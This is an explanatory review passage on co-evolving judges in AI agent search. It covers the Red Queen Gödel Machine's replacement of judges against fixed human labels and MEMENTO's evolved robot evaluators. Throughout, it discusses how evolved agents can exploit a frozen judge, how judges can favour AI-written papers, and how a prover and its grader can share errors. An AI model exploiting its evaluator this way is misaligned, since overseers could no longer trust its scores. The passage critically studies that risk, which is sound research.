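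Iacob and colleagues divide each run into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen judge scores every agent's work, alongside ordinary software tests where the task has them. The judges in the archive's workspaces are challengers, and the program tests them on examples with known answers. These answers are human accept-or-reject decisions for research papers, human grades for mathematical proofs, and the results of the benchmark's own tests for patches in the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

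When an epoch ends, the program compares the frozen judge with its challengers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If judge e has been right S times and wrong F times, the estimate is

$$b(e)=\text{the 5th percentile of }\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F)$$

A judge with 80 correct answers out of 100 scores 73%, while a challenger with 9 out of 10 scores only 64%, so the challenger would have to do well on more examples to replace it. The current judge also stays in place if the scores are tied.

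If a challenger wins, it becomes the frozen judge for the next epoch, and the program erases every score that depended on the old judge. Suppose a lenient judge accepted 45 of one writer's 50 papers, and a stricter judge then accepts 30 of 50 from a better writer. If both records stayed, the weaker writer would rank first. The program keeps scores that did not involve the old judge, such as test results. It also keeps the papers, so the new judge can score them without the writer producing them again.

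In a run where old scores were not erased, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new judge was introduced, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. Agents also stopped being replaced as outdated scores accumulated.

Each checkpoint comes after about twice as many evaluations as the one before, which limits how much old work has to be scored again. Even if every checkpoint repeated all the earlier evaluations that depended on the judge, the repeats would total at most twice the run's evaluation budget.

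### What the fixed labels can guarantee

Without the labels, a judge could win by approving whatever the current agents produce. With them, leniency helps a challenger only if it also improves agreement with the known answers. Let Q(e) be judge e's accuracy on the labels, and suppose that the program's estimates are never off by more than η. A replacement then satisfies

$$Q(\text{new judge})\ge Q(\text{old judge})-2\eta$$

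If the program checks every judge on every label, η is zero and each replacement raises accuracy. With N equally weighted labels, at most N replacements can occur, because each new judge has to get at least one more label right than the one it replaces.

The system therefore still has a fixed evaluator, the set of labels, which is used to select among judges. Selection on a fixed score can affect judges in all the ways it affects policies. The winner among dozens of judges will owe part of its lead to luck, and if the human reviewers favoured long papers, a judge with the same preference will outscore one without it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased labels would let the judges drift, and that even good labels limit the judges to the standard reflected in those labels.

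The judge is scored against past decisions about other people's papers, which the writer can't change. A single frozen judge would give the writer the whole run to find something the judge overrates. Changing the judge at checkpoints limits this, but the writer can still exploit the current judge until the next checkpoint. A weakness that shows up only on machine-written papers may never lower a judge's score, because the labelled papers are all human-written.

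The DeepSWE run shows that a code reviewer can score better on the labels and still be of little use to the search. The program replaced the reviewer 11 times, and its cautious estimate on the labels rose at each of the first three replacements, from 0.03 to 0.22 overall. Yet the six reviewers that served between the initial one and the last accepted 89–100% of the patches that passed the tests and 82–100% of those that failed. The last reviewer, with an estimate of 0.48, accepted 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones. On 337 patches judged by both the last reviewer and earlier ones, balanced accuracy was 0.64 for the last reviewer and 0.52 for the earlier ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The six earlier reviewers judged 1,114 patches and the last one judged 1,181, so about half of these verdicts came from reviewers that could barely distinguish passing patches from failing ones.

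### Results against a fixed evaluator

The baseline is a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine whose evaluator never changes. For coding, both methods used software tests, and the Red Queen version also used its changing reviewer.

| Task | Held-out test | Searches per method | Fixed evaluator | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 28 coding tasks | 1 | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | 166 coding tasks | 1 | 69.9% | 71.7% |
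| Reward design | 6 trials per search | 5 | 0.306 ± 0.128 | 0.365 ± 0.053 |

The DeepSWE result is 23 tasks solved instead of 21, and the Polyglot result is 119 instead of 116. Chance could easily produce either difference. Each method was also searched only once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between searches. On Polyglot, the Red Queen version used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to find its best agents, but this too comes from a single pair of runs.

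It is also doubtful that better judging produced the DeepSWE gain. The search generated its winning coder after only three replacements, well before it produced the one reviewer that could tell failing patches from passing ones. Iacob and colleagues suggest instead that work on the reviewer helped the coder directly. In that run, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both used. If so, a co-evolving judge might be a useful source of new variants even when its verdicts are nearly worthless.

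In the reward-design experiment, an agent wrote a reward function, and PPO used it to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the score depended on how well the robot walked. For the held-out score, the agent wrote a reward for jumping, and the score was the greatest height in metres that the robot's body reached. The Red Queen version changed the walking task instead of replacing a judge. The program added obstacles after 20 evaluations and wider ones after 50. These changes came at set points regardless of what the population did, so the evaluator was still fixed in the sense used here. The result therefore supports varying the training cases but is not evidence for or against co-evolution.

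Even that evidence is moderate. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without. If the two versions were equally good, eight successes would split at least this unevenly 44% of the time. The spreads in the table cover 30 trials per method, but the trials aren't independent because each search supplied six of them.

### Whether better results mean fewer exploits

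The higher held-out scores in coding don't show that the Red Queen coders exploit their evaluator less, because the held-out tasks use the same kind of tests as the search. A coder can also become more skilled while cheating just as often. To count exploits, somebody would have to check a sample of the successful patches against a separate standard, and Iacob and colleagues report no such count.

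They did test for one specific error, a bias towards AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. To correct such a bias, the Red Queen version collects the generated papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's objective then becomes

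$$Q_P=\frac{p_+}{2}+\frac{p_-}{4}+\frac{r_P}{4}$$

Here p₊ and p₋ are the reviewer's accuracy on human papers that people accepted and rejected, and r_P is the share of the collected papers that it rejects. A reviewer with p₊ = 0.8, p₋ = 0.9 and r_P = 0.2 scores 0.675. A reviewer with p₊ = 0.7, p₋ = 0.9 and r_P = 0.7 scores 0.75 and replaces it, even though it is less accurate on human papers.

The reviewer that won under this objective accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of papers from the two Red Queen writers. The bias seems to have gone, but the same reviewer accepted only 10% of papers from the fixed-evaluator writer, so the match depends on which writer produced the papers. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The objective treats every collected paper as a mistake by the old reviewer, whatever its quality.

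The correction also lowered accuracy on 100 held-out human papers, half of them accepted by people, from 84% with the old reviewer to 80% with the new one. The published rates imply that the old reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 good papers and 4 of the 50 bad ones, while the new one accepted 31 and 1. The new reviewer was stricter mainly because it rejected more good papers.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best Red Queen writer and 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator writer. All four reviewers, including three that had not evolved with the Red Queen writer, accepted more of its papers than of the other writer's. This is some evidence that the Red Queen writer had not just learned to exploit one reviewer, but its papers could still exploit a weakness that AI reviewers share, and no human assessed the papers.

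The proof-writing results may show an error shared by the Red Queen prover and the AI grader it evolved with. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the prover's proofs of 20 olympiad problems, while two other AI graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. For the fixed-evaluator prover, all three graders gave full marks to 45%. Excluding its own grader's marks lowers the Red Queen prover's average from 4.33 to 4.03 out of 7, still ahead of the fixed-evaluator prover's 3.60 but about level with a hand-designed system's 4.08.

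The grader may have been right, since it agreed with human grades on a held-out set better than competing graders did. After its final revision, it also gave credit for terse proofs, which this prover may tend to write. With 20 problems, the gap is only three or four proofs, which human graders could mark to settle the question.

### Evolving the evaluator first

A designer can also improve the evaluator before any policy can exploit it. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) did this for robot-control programs written by a language model. It recorded ten episodes of the initial policy, then evolved evaluator programs that turn such recordings into a score between 0 and 1 with detailed feedback. In each of five generations, the language model wrote eight candidates, and a language model picked the best by a majority of ten votes. The last generation's winner then stayed fixed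 while the policies evolved.

The two tasks were a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a robot arm moves four cubes in 15 steps, and a household task with food, a microwave and a fridge. Over three runs each, the final policies succeeded in 97% and 100% of episodes, respectively. When Sygkounas and colleagues used the model's first evaluator without evolving it, no policy completed either task. The quality of a fixed evaluator can evidently matter a great deal, at least when success comes only after a long series of correct actions.

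They also compared the evaluator's scores with actual success, which the program recorded but never used for selection. Across 54 selected policies per task, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.87. These figures partly reflect the wide range of policies, many of which never succeeded. The final policies are more informative because they had undergone the most selection on the score. On the puzzle, these policies averaged a score of 0.99 with 97% success, which left little room for an exploit. However, the search ran for only five generations of 24 policies, and both tasks have a clear definition of success.

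Freezing the evaluator before the policies evolve keeps the two from adapting to each other, which rules out cycling. But the evaluator is based on only ten episodes of the initial policy's behaviour, so later policies may fail in ways those episodes didn't show. Sygkounas and colleagues did not test whether the evaluator should then evolve again, but they propose testing this in future work. A new evaluator chosen only by a language model's votes could share the policies' errors. The success records that MEMENTO already keeps could guard against this, as fixed labels do in the Red Queen Gödel Machine.
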